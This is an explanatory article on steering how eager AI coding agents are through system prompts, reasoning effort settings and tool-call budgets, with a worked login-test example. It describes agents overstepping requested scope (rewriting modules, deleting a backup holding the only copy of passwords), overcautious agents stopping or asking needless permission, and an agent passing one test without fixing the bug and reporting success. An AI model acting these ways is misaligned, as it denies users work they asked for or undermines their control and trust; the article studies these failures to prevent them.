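# Controlling how eager AI agents are with system prompts, reasoning effort and tool budgets

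## What agent eagerness is and which settings affect it

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly calls tools, such as a file search, a web query or a computer command, and reads the results until it ends its turn. Eagerness is how readily the agent keeps working, explores and acts on its own rather than stopping or asking. An agent that isn't eager enough hands back half-finished work or asks permission for something the user has already requested. An agent that is too eager keeps searching long after it has the answer or makes changes nobody asked for.

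People who deploy agents can shift this balance without retraining the model. OpenAI used the word "eagerness" in its advice to programmers working with GPT-5, its main model of 2025. It told them to give the model a tool budget and to specify when it should be more or less thorough and when it should check in with the user.

### The agent loop

OpenAI and its rival Anthropic describe the loop in nearly the same way. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, covers OpenAI's coding agent, Codex; Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* covers the software behind its own coding agent, Claude Code. The steps are these:

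1. The harness, which is the software around the model, puts together a prompt. It contains the system prompt (standing instructions from the developer, which the model reads before the user's request), descriptions of the available tools, and the request itself.
2. The model reads the prompt and produces either a message to the user or a tool call, for example an instruction to list the files in a folder.
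3. If the output is a tool call, the harness runs it and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
4. The model reads the longer prompt and produces output again.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the model produces a message with no tool call in it. The turn is then over and control returns to the user.

An agent can tell a user which files are in a folder in a round or two, while restructuring a module and updating its tests can take dozens of tool calls. Bolin writes that an agent could make hundreds in a single turn.

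The last step matters most for eagerness, because the basic loop doesn't check whether the work is finished. The turn ends when the model writes a message instead of calling a tool, even if that message only describes a plan for unfinished work or asks the user a question. So an agent that asks a question also stops working until somebody answers. Developers can avoid this pause by providing a suitable question tool, which, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, lets the model ask for clarification while continuing any work that doesn't depend on the answer.

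The harness also supplies the limits. Codex puts a message near the start of the prompt that lists the folders the agent may write to and explains when the model should ask permission for a command. This is a soft limit, since the model might ignore it. Codex also runs shell commands inside a sandbox, a closed-off environment. This is a hard limit because software enforces it whatever the model writes. Bolin points out that the sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from other suppliers must enforce their own guardrails. Anthropic's harness checks tool calls against permission rules. When it refuses a call, the model receives the refusal as the tool's result and typically tries a different approach or reports that it could not proceed.

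### The failing login test

Suppose a user asks a coding agent why a project's login test fails. The cause is one line in the login module that compares a session's expiry time, which is stored in UTC, with the local time. Sessions last one hour, so on a machine whose clock is two hours ahead of UTC, every session looks expired as soon as it starts.

One agent runs the test, reads the error, replies that the session seems to have expired, and asks whether it should look at the login code. The user's original question already covered that, but the user still has to type "yes" and wait.

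Another agent runs the test, opens the login module and finds the faulty comparison. It reruns the test with the clock set to universal time, and the test passes. It then tells the user what caused the failure and which line is responsible, mentions the one-line fix it could make, and ends its turn without changing any files.

A more eager agent finds the same line just as quickly. It fixes the comparison, then moves session handling into a new module, replaces the date library, adds eleven tests and edits a settings file. The login test passes, but the user wanted to know what was wrong and now has several hundred lines to review.

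The agent that stopped at the error message underreached, meaning that it stopped, asked or narrowed the work when the request already authorized continuing. The agent that rewrote the module overreached, meaning that it did more than the request authorized. Both judgments depend on how the request is worded. In a session that Anthropic uses as an illustration, the prompt "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" authorizes an edit. The agent runs the tests, reads two files, edits one, reruns the tests and reports.

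The boundary is less clear for "why" questions than the example suggests, because many people who ask why a test fails would also like it fixed. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends restraint. Its suggested wording tells the model to answer a question with an assessment and to apply a fix only when the user requests it. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* describes the opposite problem, in which a model asked "can you suggest some changes" sometimes only suggests them when the user wanted them made. Restraint still seems better for the login test, because a user who did want the fix only has to send one more message, whereas undoing an unwanted rewrite takes much longer.

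### Four behaviors that move separately

"Eager" is one word for at least four things:

- Persistence is how long an agent keeps working before it hands control back to the user.
- Breadth of exploration is how much it reads and searches along the way.
- Scope of changes is how much it alters, measured against the request's scope: the set of actions and changes that the request authorizes, explicitly or by clear implication.
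- Readiness to ask is how easily it turns to the user for a decision, a missing fact or permission.

The agent that rewrote the login module went beyond the scope of the request, and it should have asked first. It explored no more than the agent that answered the question.

Agents in real use show the same separation. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a test of agents on 100 research tasks, describes a failure that was almost entirely one of persistence. An agent running Qwen3.7-Max wrote down a hypothesis, announced that it was ready for the next instruction and ended its turn after about 65 seconds. It had run no experiment, and it scored zero.

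Coding agents can also keep working too long while changing almost nothing. *Termination Lag* (2026) tracked agents from their first edit to the end of the run and found that they continued well after the code was correct. Verification took up 48 to 63% of the remaining steps and exploration another 15 to 29%, while further source code edits were rare in most settings. Some of this checking was necessary because an agent cannot see the tests that will grade its work and has to find its own evidence. The rest cost time and money, but it is hard to say it violated the user's request.

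Stopping coding agents sooner would barely reduce their unneeded edits, according to *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026). The researchers split the final changes from successful runs by 18 models into blocks, then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. If the tests still passed, they counted the block as unneeded. On a standard set of Python tasks, about 11% of the agents' code blocks were unneeded. The steps in which agents wrote the fix itself produced 83% of the unneeded code, while exploring, reproducing the bug and probing it produced only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks. Simulating an earlier stop raised the needed share of the code from 70.0% to 71.0%.

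"Unneeded" here does not mean "unauthorized", and human developers' code contained about as much unneeded code on the same test. But the finding suggests that the excess enters while the agent writes the fix, so capping running time is a poor way to prevent it.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt doesn't authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a sensitive place such as a folder of access keys. In the paper's main example, a user casually asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are trash, two belong to the project, and one is an old-looking backup that holds the only copy of the live system's passwords. A cautious agent deletes the trash and asks about the rest, while an overeager one deletes the backup too and still completes the task as stated. The paper therefore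 treats overeagerness as a problem of authorization rather than ability, and a more skilled agent could make the same mistake just as easily.

An agent can ask too little or too much. *AgentAbstain* (2026) lists eight kinds of situation in which an agent should hold back. For example, if a necessary detail is missing, the agent should ask before committing, and if an action is risky, it should flag the risk and seek explicit confirmation. The paper also counts it as an error when an agent refuses merely because the user's instruction differs from what the agent expected.

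The same model can be too eager in some ways and not eager enough in others. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.1* describes this mix in Fable 5.1, the predecessor of its current top public model. On long tasks, Fable 5.1 sometimes stops too early and describes what it would do next, or asks permission for a step that the request already covered. When asked to build an open-ended feature, it may also go beyond the scope by fixing nearby code and committing more test files than the change warrants. At low effort it explores too little, as it is less likely than its own predecessor to search and more likely to answer from memory. Anthropic doesn't say how often any of these behaviors occur.

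An instruction meant to change one part of eagerness can also affect another. Anthropic reports that its instruction against unrequested extras substantially reduces them, with no measurable change in task success. Its instruction for finishing long tasks tells the model that nobody is watching and that questions will block the work, but Anthropic warns that this can also make the model less likely to ask about requests that really are ambiguous.

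### Where the levers act

Written instructions enter at the first step of the loop, usually in the system prompt, and the model rereads them on every pass. They are soft limits that a developer can use to target a single behavior, for instance by telling the agent in the login example to report causes and not change any files.

Reasoning effort is a setting, sent with each request, whose named levels, such as low or high, shift how much a model thinks and often how much work it does. Hallie (2026), in *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, writes that effort governs how many files Claude reads, how much it verifies and how far it continues before checking in. At low effort, it tends to ask for context instead of using tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) to find out. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building with GPT-5* similarly describes effort as controlling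 how much the model thinks and how readily it calls tools. Changing the effort level therefore affects several of the four behaviors at once.

A tool-call budget is the number of tool calls an agent is told or allowed to use on a task. A stopping criterion is a stated condition under which the agent should end its search or its turn. If the budget appears only in the prompt, the limit is soft, meaning the agent can exceed it. The harness can also count calls and enforce a limit. Anthropic's software can cap both the rounds of tool use and the money spent, but sets no limit on either by default. Such a cap applies even if the task is unfinished. With a maximum of two rounds, the agent in the "Fix the failing tests" session would have stopped after reading the files and before making the edit.

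Other hard limits restrict what an agent may do rather than how long it may run. Before step 3, the harness can block a tool, require a person's approval to use it, or confine it to a sandbox. Blocking the file editor would have stopped the agent from rewriting the login module with that tool, but an agent that can run the test through an unrestricted shell can usually write files through it as well.

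Training sets the agent's default behavior when it has no instructions about how eager to be, and determines how the other soft levers work. Anthropic trained its models to behave differently at each effort level, Hallie explains, and their parameters are fixed by the time a user sends a request.

### Four views and four disagreements

OpenAI and Anthropic both recommend several levers at once, so the views that follow are mostly about which lever should do the main work.

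People who favor written instructions argue that only words can distinguish the four behaviors and fit them to a particular job. Others favor the effort setting because the developer has already tuned it, so nobody has to guess at wording. Budgets and stopping rules appeal to those who want a limit they can count and, if necessary, enforce. The argument for training is that most people will never change a setting and should get sensible behavior anyway. Hallie tells Claude Code users that most of the time they shouldn't be thinking about effort or model choice at all.

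These views part on four questions of fact and principle:

- Do written limits hold? An instruction costs almost nothing to add, but a model may drop it halfway through a long task, or may respect only the boundaries that someone spelled out.
- Does more effort widen what an agent touches? Anthropic supplies an instruction against unrequested tidying at higher effort, which suggests that it can. OpenAI recommends higher effort for persisting through the final checks, which is a different effect and a welcome one.
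- Do instructions survive a change of model? Prompts that once pushed a reluctant model to use its tools can make a newer one overuse them, as Anthropic found with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.
- Who should choose the default? The company that trains the model knows how it tends to behave, the business that deploys it knows the job and carries much of the risk, and the user who asked about the login test is the only one who knows whether a fix would be welcome.

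## The case for steering agents with written instructions

A developer may want an agent that searches less but finishes more of its work, or one that edits code freely but asks before deleting a file. The developer can specify either behavior with two sentences in the system prompt, but not with an effort level or a cap on tool calls. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish sample instructions for this purpose, and most of them target one or two aspects of eagerness.

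### Why developers start with the prompt

Instructions are quick to write and take effect on the next request. In its guide for startups, OpenAI writes that careful prompt tuning and testing quickly resolve most cases of overthinking, excessive deference to the user and overuse of tools. It recommends changing one thing at a time and recording the effect, which is easy when each change is a sentence. With GPT-5.1, a later model, OpenAI found that small prompt changes often made agents much more reliable. These are a vendor's impressions from working with customers, not measurements, though the startup guide draws on experience with hundreds of companies.

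Anthropic tells developers using Fable 5 that a brief instruction can steer most behaviors, so the instructions don't have to list every case. To stop the model from pausing too often, Anthropic suggests one sentence that limits pauses to destructive or irreversible actions, real changes of scope, and input that only the user can provide.

An instruction can also fit a particular job. For example, in *GPT-5 prompting guide*, OpenAI's main text on eagerness, Kotha, Lee and Zakariasson (2025) recommend that a shopping agent check with the user before paying if it is even slightly uncertain, but almost never before searching. A general setting that made the agent more cautious would slow down both payments and searches.

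Anyone who works on the product can read such a rule. A support manager who has never trained a model can point out if the sentence about payments is wrong. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) makes a similar argument for publishing the company's rules for its models, because a written target helps people tell whether a behavior is intended or a bug.

Finally, an instruction can include the reason for it. Anthropic gives the example of an application that reads the model's replies aloud. The developer could simply ban ellipses, but explaining that the speech software can't pronounce them lets the model generalize, presumably to other symbols with the same problem.

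Giving a model reasons also affects how eager it is. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, tested GPT-5 before its release and found that the model sometimes interrupted long tasks to ask for clarification or next steps. Kotha and colleagues report that Cursor reduced these interruptions by describing to the model how its product works. The editor shows the agent's edits as proposals that the user can undo or reject. This gives the model a reason to go ahead without asking, because a wrong edit does little harm.

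### Why models follow instructions

Companies train their models to follow instructions from developers. OpenAI uses a "chain of command", which ranks instructions by source and has the model follow the higher-ranked one when two conflict. OpenAI's hard rules come first, and neither developers nor users can override them. Defaults rank below them, and OpenAI describes these as the model's best guess when nobody has stated a preference. Defaults mostly determine how much initiative a model takes, so a developer can usually change it with a sentence.

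Written instructions also supply information the model needs. OpenAI points out that the model rarely has information about the user's full situation or the safeguards outside the conversation. For example, an agent can't determine from a folder of code whether a reviewer will check every edit or whether the next save will go straight to paying customers.

Training doesn't guarantee any of this. OpenAI acknowledges that no training process covers every situation and that a model can learn the right behavior for the wrong reasons.

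### Instructions about when to stop

To make GPT-5 more eager, Kotha and colleagues recommend raising the reasoning effort and adding a persistence prompt with four instructions. The model should keep going until it has completely resolved the request, and it should end its turn only when it is sure that it has solved the problem. When it is uncertain, it should work out the most reasonable approach and continue. Instead of asking the user to confirm an assumption, it should choose a sensible one, act on it and record it for the user to check afterward.

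An agent with this prompt would be much less likely to stop at the login test's error message and ask whether to open the login code. But it could also encourage the unwanted edit. The user asked why the test fails, and a model that has to be sure the problem is solved could easily conclude that it must get the test to pass before it stops.

Another weakness of the prompt is that it justifies not asking on the grounds that the model "can always adjust later". That is true of an edit that can be undone, but not of a payment. Used alone, the prompt suits an agent that can take only reversible actions. Kotha and colleagues recommend that developers also state which actions are safe and when, if ever, the model may hand the task back.

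For less eagerness, their guide has a context-gathering prompt, which limits how widely the agent explores. It works as follows:

1. The agent starts with a broad search, then runs several narrower ones at the same time without repeating queries.
2. It stops searching when it can name the exact content to change, or when about 70% of the top results point to the same area.
3. If the results conflict, it runs one more set of searches and then proceeds.
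4. It reads only the code that it will modify or directly relies on.
5. It searches again only if a check fails or something new and unknown turns up.

In the login example, the agent would read the faulty comparison and the function that supplies the expiry time. It would leave the rest of the session code alone.

GPT-5 gathers information thoroughly by default, so if it is told to search very little, it may have no acceptable way to finish. Kotha and colleagues therefore add what they call an escape hatch to a stricter version of the prompt that limits the number of tool calls. It allows the model to answer "even if it might not be fully correct".

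Developers can also define the finished result and leave the method to the model. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing what a good result looks like, which constraints matter and what the final answer should contain. For coding agents, OpenAI also recommends including acceptance criteria, the conditions that finished work has to meet.

A clear definition of "done" can show an agent that an early guess is incomplete and let it stop once it has a correct answer. Letting it stop matters because *Termination Lag* found that coding agents often keep checking long after their code works. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* suggests that the model complete the required checks, then repeat or widen them only if a new change, a failure or an unresolved concern justifies it.

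### Instructions about whether to act

Anthropic offers developers two opposite prompts. With the first, Claude makes changes by default instead of only suggesting them. If the user's intent is unclear, it infers the most useful action and uses its tools to find missing details. With the second, Claude changes nothing unless the user clearly asks it to, and responds to unclear requests with information, research and recommendations.

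The prompts would make little difference to "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts", because that request clearly asks for an edit. They matter more when the user could want either an edit or an explanation. If the user asks why the login test fails, an agent with the first prompt might well fix the faulty line, while an agent with the second would identify the line without changing it. Both agents might read the same files, so the prompts mainly control how much the agent changes. Neither prompt tells the agent to ask the user what they want when a request is ambiguous.

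Whether an agent should act by default depends on what happens when it makes a wrong edit. Acting by default is reasonable in an editor like Cursor's, where the user can reject each change, but it is a poor default for an agent that writes directly to a live system.

Developers can avoid choosing one default for everything by sorting requests into types. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* does this in a few sentences. If the user asks for an answer, explanation, review, diagnosis or plan, the model inspects the relevant material and reports. If the user asks it to change, build or fix something, it makes the local changes that the request covers and runs harmless checks without asking. It must get confirmation before making purchases, taking destructive actions, changing outside systems or substantially expanding the scope. Under both this policy and Anthropic's suggested wording for Fable 5, the login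 question would count as a request for a diagnosis.

People often phrase orders as questions, though, so the agent can misclassify them. For GPT-6, OpenAI suggests instructing the model to treat "can you...", "I want to..." and "help me..." as requests to do the work. Anthropic instead advises users to be more direct and say "change this function". With OpenAI's approach, users can be less careful about their wording, but the agent may do something when the user only wanted to know whether it was possible.

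### Instructions about risky actions and extra findings

An agent that never asks for confirmation will eventually delete something important, but constant questions are tiresome. Many sample prompts address this by separating reversible actions from irreversible ones. Anthropic wrote one for Claude Opus 4.6, which without guidance might delete files or post to outside services. The prompt lets the model do ordinary work such as editing files and running tests freely, but requires it to ask before deleting files or branches, overwriting published work, sending messages or changing systems that other people use.

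Under the same prompt, the agent must also not take destructive shortcuts when it meets an obstacle, such as skipping a safety check or discarding unfamiliar files that could be somebody's unfinished work. This rule applies fairly directly to the old-looking backup in the folder-tidying task that Qu and colleagues describe.

Developers can also change when an agent asks a question. OpenAI suggests that GPT-6 finish all the work it is already authorized to do before asking for approval. An agent that needs permission to publish a website would build and check the site first, then ask. The user still decides, but has a finished result to review and doesn't have to wait for it afterward.

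Agents need a separate instruction for problems they find outside the task, because a rule about risk wouldn't stop them from fixing a small bug nearby, which is usually reversible. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic suggests that the model leave existing bugs, slow code and behavior the request doesn't mention alone unless the requested feature can't work without changing them. The model should report them in its summary. If the task is ambiguous, it should build only for the most likely interpretation and state that assumption.

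This instruction limits what the agent leaves behind without limiting how it investigates. The model may verify its work in any way, including with temporary scripts, but it should add permanent tests only if the user asks for them or the project already keeps tests for that kind of change. The last line reminds the model to implement everything the user asked for, since several sentences about doing less might otherwise lead it to skip part of the task.

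### Why the Fable 5.1 prompt has two parts

Because Fable 5.1 sometimes stops too early on long tasks, Anthropic wrote a two-part system prompt for them that combines several of these instructions.

The first part makes the model more persistent. It opens with the statement that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions, which Anthropic says accounts for much of the effect. It then instructs the model to proceed with reversible actions that follow from the request, and to stop only for destructive actions or real changes of scope. Before ending its turn, the model should check its last paragraph and, if that paragraph contains a plan, a question or a promise of further work, do the work immediately.

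The second part sets the scope. The user's request, or a plan the user has approved, defines what the agent has to deliver, and the agent shouldn't quietly narrow, widen or replace it. If one part of the work is blocked, the agent completes the rest and explains what it left out. At the end, it suggests any cleanup the task didn't call for instead of doing it.

Both parts are useful because an instruction to finish the job doesn't define the job. Suppose the user writes "fix the login test", and the agent has only the first part, the instruction to finish. It corrects the faulty comparison and then notices an outdated date library. Replacing the library is reversible and related to the bug, so the agent could treat it as part of finishing. Under pressure to finish, the agent might also do too little, making this one test pass without correcting the comparison and then reporting success. The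 second part, which sets the scope, rules out both. An agent with only the scope instructions would know to correct the comparison, but would be more likely to stop and ask, "Shall I apply this?"

The two parts overlap somewhat. The first makes an exception for questions, telling the agent to report its findings and stop, and the second includes another reminder to carry out steps instead of announcing them. Anthropic recommends using both, but says a developer short on space can use the first alone and keep most of the effect. That advice is about early stopping, so a developer mainly worried about unrequested changes would lose the more useful part by following it.

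The opening sentence also has to be true. Anthropic notes that stopping to check suits work done alongside a user, who can answer questions. If a product needs the model to stop for particular confirmations, Anthropic advises keeping the sentence as written and listing those confirmations directly after it.

### A prompt for the login test

A developer could combine the main kinds of instruction in a short system prompt:

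> Keep working until you have dealt with the user's request, and don't ask permission for steps it already covers. If the user asks why something happens, explain it but don't edit the project's files, because the team agrees on changes to login code before anyone makes them. Run tests and read files freely, but ask before changing anything shared, such as settings on the test machine. If you notice other problems, list them at the end of your reply instead of fixing them. You have explained a failing test when you can name the line responsible and a test run supports your explanation.

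With this prompt, the agent should run the test, find the comparison between a UTC time and a local time, rerun the test in UTC to confirm the cause, and report. A capable model might do the same with no prompt, but each sentence of the prompt makes one particular failure less likely.

Without the sentence about continuing to work, the agent may stop at the error message, say that the session seems to have expired, and offer to look at the login code.

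If the developer removes the sentence about "why" questions, the agent is told to deal with the request and has no rule against editing, so it may well correct the line. The correction would probably be right, but the team wanted to agree on it first. Removing only the reason would have a smaller effect. The agent would still leave the existing files alone, but it would have less guidance in cases the sentence doesn't mention, such as whether to prepare the fix in a separate copy of the project.

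The sentence about shared settings matters because the agent can confirm its answer either by switching to UTC for a single test run or by changing the time zone of the whole test machine. The second option would affect everyone else's work on the machine, and it would hide the bug because the login test would start passing for the whole team.

Removing the sentence about other problems changes little at first, because the agent isn't editing files yet, though the agent may not mention that the password-reset code contains the same mistake. The removal matters more once the user replies "go ahead and fix it", because the agent may then also correct the password-reset code and replace the date library.

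Without the last sentence, the agent has no criterion for when to stop. It could stop at "The session seems to have expired", which is an explanation of a sort. It could also find the right line and then make another twenty tool calls to rule out causes that nobody suspected.

### When instructions backfire

Suppose a colleague, after an unrelated accident, adds "ALWAYS confirm with the user before running anything" to the login prompt. The prompt now both allows and forbids running tests without asking. This kind of mistake does more harm when a model follows instructions carefully. Kotha and colleagues write that contradictions can damage GPT-5's work more than that of other models, because GPT-5 uses up reasoning trying to reconcile the conflicting instructions, while another model might simply pick one.

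Their example is a prompt for an assistant that schedules medical appointments. One line forbids scheduling without the patient's explicit consent on record. Another tells the assistant to assign urgent cases to the earliest same-day slot without contacting the patient. The prompt also tells it to look up the patient's profile before doing anything else, but to direct emergencies to 911 immediately.

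OpenAI repairs the example by stating the exceptions. The assistant now skips the lookup in an emergency, and it assigns the urgent slot after informing the patient. This makes the emergency rule clear, but the consent rule still isn't, because informing a patient is different from obtaining the patient's recorded consent. OpenAI wrote the example to teach this lesson and still left a gap in the repaired version, so ordinary developers will leave gaps too.

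Anthropic's own sample prompts can also conflict. Its general prompt about risky actions lets Claude proceed once a person agrees, but its prompt for agents that handle money forbids Claude from sending a payment even with approval. Anthropic explains that the payment rule takes priority. It also warns that in some products, the person sees a payment request only after Claude calls the payment tool. Because the prompt forbids that call, the person never gets anything to approve. Anthropic suggests either providing a separate tool that only requests a payment, or removing the two sentences that cause the problem and having a person approve every payment call.

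Contradictions are hard to avoid because several people write the text that an agent reads. Besides the system prompt and the user's request, this text may include project notes and "skills", which are files of instructions that the agent loads for particular kinds of work. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) describes cases from the company's own use of Claude Code in which the same request contained both "leave documentation as appropriate" and "DO NOT add comments". Claude could usually work out what the user wanted, but had to think harder.

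Such conflicts can make an agent do too little. OpenAI warns that unclear or conflicting guidance in a skill file may cause GPT-6 Astra to pause and leave work unfinished. It recommends stating that the user's instructions take priority over a skill's. It also suggests having the model name the file and quote the line that made it stop, so the developer can find and fix the conflict. The chain of command helps less when the conflicting lines are in the same system prompt, since they have the same author and authority.

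Emphatic instructions can also make an agent search too much. Cursor's prompt for earlier models told them to "Be THOROUGH" and get the full picture before replying. GPT-5 was already thorough, and on small tasks the instruction often made it search repeatedly for things it already knew. According to Kotha and colleagues, Cursor softened the wording, and the model became better at deciding when to search while still working independently. OpenAI's *GPT-5 for Coding* generalizes this lesson and advises against overly firm language. For Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, Anthropic similarly recommends replacing "CRITICAL: You MUST use this tool when..." with "Use this tool when...", which keeps the condition that helps the model decide.

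Repeating an instruction can have the same effect as emphasizing it. OpenAI warns that repeating phrases such as "ask first" or "wait for approval" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe, expected actions. It advises developers to name the safe actions, keep the whole policy in one place and state each rule once. In the login example, the colleague who was worried about accidents should have edited the existing sentence about shared settings instead of adding a more emphatic one.

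In a sample of OpenAI's internal tests of coding agents, shorter system prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15% and cut token use by 41 to 66%. OpenAI calls these figures directional, and they don't show how much of the gain came from removing contradictions, since shortening a prompt can also mean removing examples and trimming tool descriptions.

Anthropic deleted over 80% of Claude Code's system prompt for its more advanced models, with no measurable loss on its coding evaluations. This suggests that not every line of a long prompt is useful. It is weaker evidence against short instructions that set boundaries, because an agent can pass a coding test and still edit a file that the user wanted left alone.

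## The case for steering agents with the reasoning effort setting

The system prompt for the login test took five sentences, and one careless addition made it contradict itself. With reasoning effort, the developer only picks a level, such as "medium", and the model's training determines how it responds to that level.

### Why one general setting appeals to developers

A developer who sets an effort level doesn't have to choose between prompt wordings such as "be thorough" and "be reasonably thorough", or soften the wording later as Cursor did.

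The effort level also affects every turn, according to Hallie, because it sets how thorough and certain Claude has to be before it treats a task as done. A written rule about searching matters only when the agent is about to search, and the developer has to foresee that situation to write the rule. In Hallie's example, Claude has a debugging plan with three hypotheses. If the first check finds the bug, Claude will typically skip the other two, although at higher effort it is more inclined to check them anyway. Similarly, an agent working on the login test could drop the rest of its plan once the test passed in UTC, without a stopping rule written for that case.

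Developers can also test every reasoning effort level, since most models have only three to six. A team can run the same tasks at each level and compare the results, but it can't try every possible wording of a prompt.

Prompting can be a poor substitute for a higher effort setting. If Claude Opus 4.7 reasons too shallowly about a complex problem, Anthropic's *Effort* recommends raising the effort level instead of trying to compensate with the prompt. Developers should add a sentence asking the model to think carefully only if they have to keep effort low for speed.

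Lowering the effort setting can also save money without changing models. Anthropic advises users who are near their usage limits to try lower effort on a new model before switching to an older or smaller one. It argues that the new model keeps its judgment and mainly spends less time planning, exploring and checking. It also reports that a frontier model at medium or low effort often outperforms an older one at high or maximum effort, though it gives no figures.

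But the effort setting can't give the agent facts, such as that the team agrees on changes to login code before anyone makes them. More effort also doesn't help much when the model lacks ability. Hallie's rule of thumb is to raise the effort if Claude skipped a file or didn't run the tests, and to choose a more capable model if it had everything it needed, clearly tried and still got the answer wrong. OpenAI is more cautious about the setting and tells developers to treat it as a tuning knob, not as the main way to recover quality. The case for using the setting is therefore strongest when the agent does roughly the right kind of work but too much or too little of it.

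### Levels and defaults at the three main vendors

OpenAI has used seven names for reasoning effort levels across its models: none, minimal, low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Each model accepts only some of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* model page lists five levels, starting at low, and names no default. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects "none". OpenAI suggests low for jobs such as drafting and customer support, and medium for most coding agents and research. It recommends high for hard debugging and planning, and xhigh for long runs such as security reviews, if tests show the results justify the extra time.

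Anthropic's current models all have the same five effort levels. According to Anthropic, Claude at high uses as many tokens as the task needs for excellent results. Medium uses moderately fewer tokens, and low uses far fewer but makes Claude somewhat less capable. Anthropic intends xhigh for agents that run for more than half an hour and may use millions of tokens. At max, Claude uses tokens without regard to their cost. For Fable 5.2, Anthropic recommends starting at high, because gains above that level are uneven. It recommends max only for testing the limits of the model's ability and for the rare task where time and money don't matter.

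Google calls its setting the thinking level. Gemini 4 Argon has three levels, according to Google's *Gemini thinking*. Google Cloud's *Berpikir*, an Indonesian-language guide to the same setting, adds that Gemini 4 Hydrogen has a fourth level, xhigh. It also says that Gemini 4 Carbon defaults to medium but a version for cybersecurity work defaults to high, so the default evidently depends on the job as well as the model.

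| Model | Levels | Default |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | none listed |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high |
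| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium |
| Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon | low, medium, high | medium |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | low, medium, high, xhigh | high |

Leaving effort out of a request to Claude has exactly the same effect as setting it to the default level, so every request runs at some effort level.

### Thinking alone or everything the model writes

Vendors define the setting differently. OpenAI describes effort as guiding how much the model thinks, and Google's thinking level likewise covers the reasoning a model does before it responds. Anthropic applies effort to every token the model produces, including its thinking, tool calls and their arguments, and messages to the user.

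An agent acts by writing tool calls, and Anthropic's effort setting affects those calls directly, so it still works on models that let a developer turn thinking off. At lower levels, Claude tends to make fewer calls, combine several operations into one and start work without announcing a plan. At higher levels, it may make more calls, explain its plan first and write fuller code comments, which end up in the user's files.

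The two kinds of setting probably differ less in practice than in definition. A model's thinking shapes its next tool call, so a model that thinks less may also search less. OpenAI included tool calls in its description of GPT-5's setting, and its current guide reserves "none" for tasks that don't benefit from chains of tool calls. Google Cloud recommends "high" for work that uses tools over many turns. Still, if a setting is defined by thinking alone, a model could think only briefly between steps and make many tool calls.

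Effort barely changes the length of replies on Fable 5.2, and a lower level doesn't reliably shorten them on Claude Opus 5, although Anthropic says the setting covers all tokens. Anthropic tells developers who want shorter replies to ask for them in the prompt. OpenAI offers a separate verbosity setting for this.

### How a model can learn to respond to a level

Hallie writes that the reasoning effort level reaches the model as one more input alongside the prompt. Anthropic's advice on costs also suggests this, explaining that the effort value for a whole request helps shape the final prompt the model receives.

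Hallie doesn't explain how Anthropic trained its models to respond to the reasoning effort setting. The OpenAI and Google guides to the setting describe what the levels are for, but not the training tasks, the scoring or how each company decided how much work "high" should mean.

Reinforcement learning offers one fairly simple way to do it. In this kind of training, a developer scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behavior more likely. The developer could include the effort level in each prompt and charge for tokens at a price that depends on the level:

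> score = success − price × tokens

Each attempt scores 1 if it solves the task and 0 if it doesn't, minus a penalty for every token used. The penalty per token is smaller at higher effort settings. To get the best average score, the model should keep working only while the next piece of work raises its chance of success by more than the added penalty.

Suppose each extra thousand tokens must raise the agent's chance of being right by at least 5 percentage points at low effort, but only 0.5 points at high effort. The agent has found the faulty line in the login module, and its explanation has a 96% chance of being right. Rerunning the test in UTC would take 2,000 tokens and raise that chance to 99%, a gain of 3 points. At low effort the rerun would have to gain 10 points, so the agent should skip it and answer. At high effort it would have to gain only 1 point, so the agent should run it.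 If the explanation had only a 60% chance of being right, the same rerun would gain 39 points and be worth doing at both levels.

The formula also shows how the two definitions of effort could arise. If the developer penalizes only thinking tokens, the setting mainly controls thinking, whereas penalizing everything the model writes also discourages tool calls. Neither score penalizes unrequested changes except through the tokens they use. Extra edits would therefore lower the score less at high effort, and the developer would need a separate penalty to discourage them.

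This is only an illustration, and the numbers are invented. A developer could also train a model on short and long solutions labeled with their effort levels, or penalize it for missing a target length. The three vendors may use different methods.

### Why an effort level is not a token budget

Anthropic calls effort "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". It says that Claude still thinks about sufficiently difficult problems at a low level, but less than it would about the same problems at a higher level. The prices in the example work the same way, since they make extra work more or less worthwhile without setting a token limit. A hard task at low effort can therefore use more tokens than an easy task at high effort.

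Simple tasks shouldn't grow much at high effort either. Hallie writes that Claude generally won't inflate its work on them, and that Anthropic watches for overthinking during training because it makes the model less effective. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* similarly describes thinking levels as "relative allowances for thinking rather than strict token guarantees". Google Cloud warns that Gemini may answer a request without thinking at all, whatever level the developer has set.

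Earlier controls used numbers. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, a developer could set a thinking budget from 128 to 32,768 tokens. If the developer set none, the model chose its own, up to 8,192 tokens. Google Cloud describes even this budget as a flexible limit. From Gemini 3 onward, Google replaced it with named levels, which *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* (Basu Mallick and Schmid, 2025) presented as a simplification. Anthropic had a thinking budget too, and Claude Opus 4.5 accepts both a budget and an effort level. For that model, Anthropic advises choosing an effort level for the task first and then a budget for the depth of reasoning.

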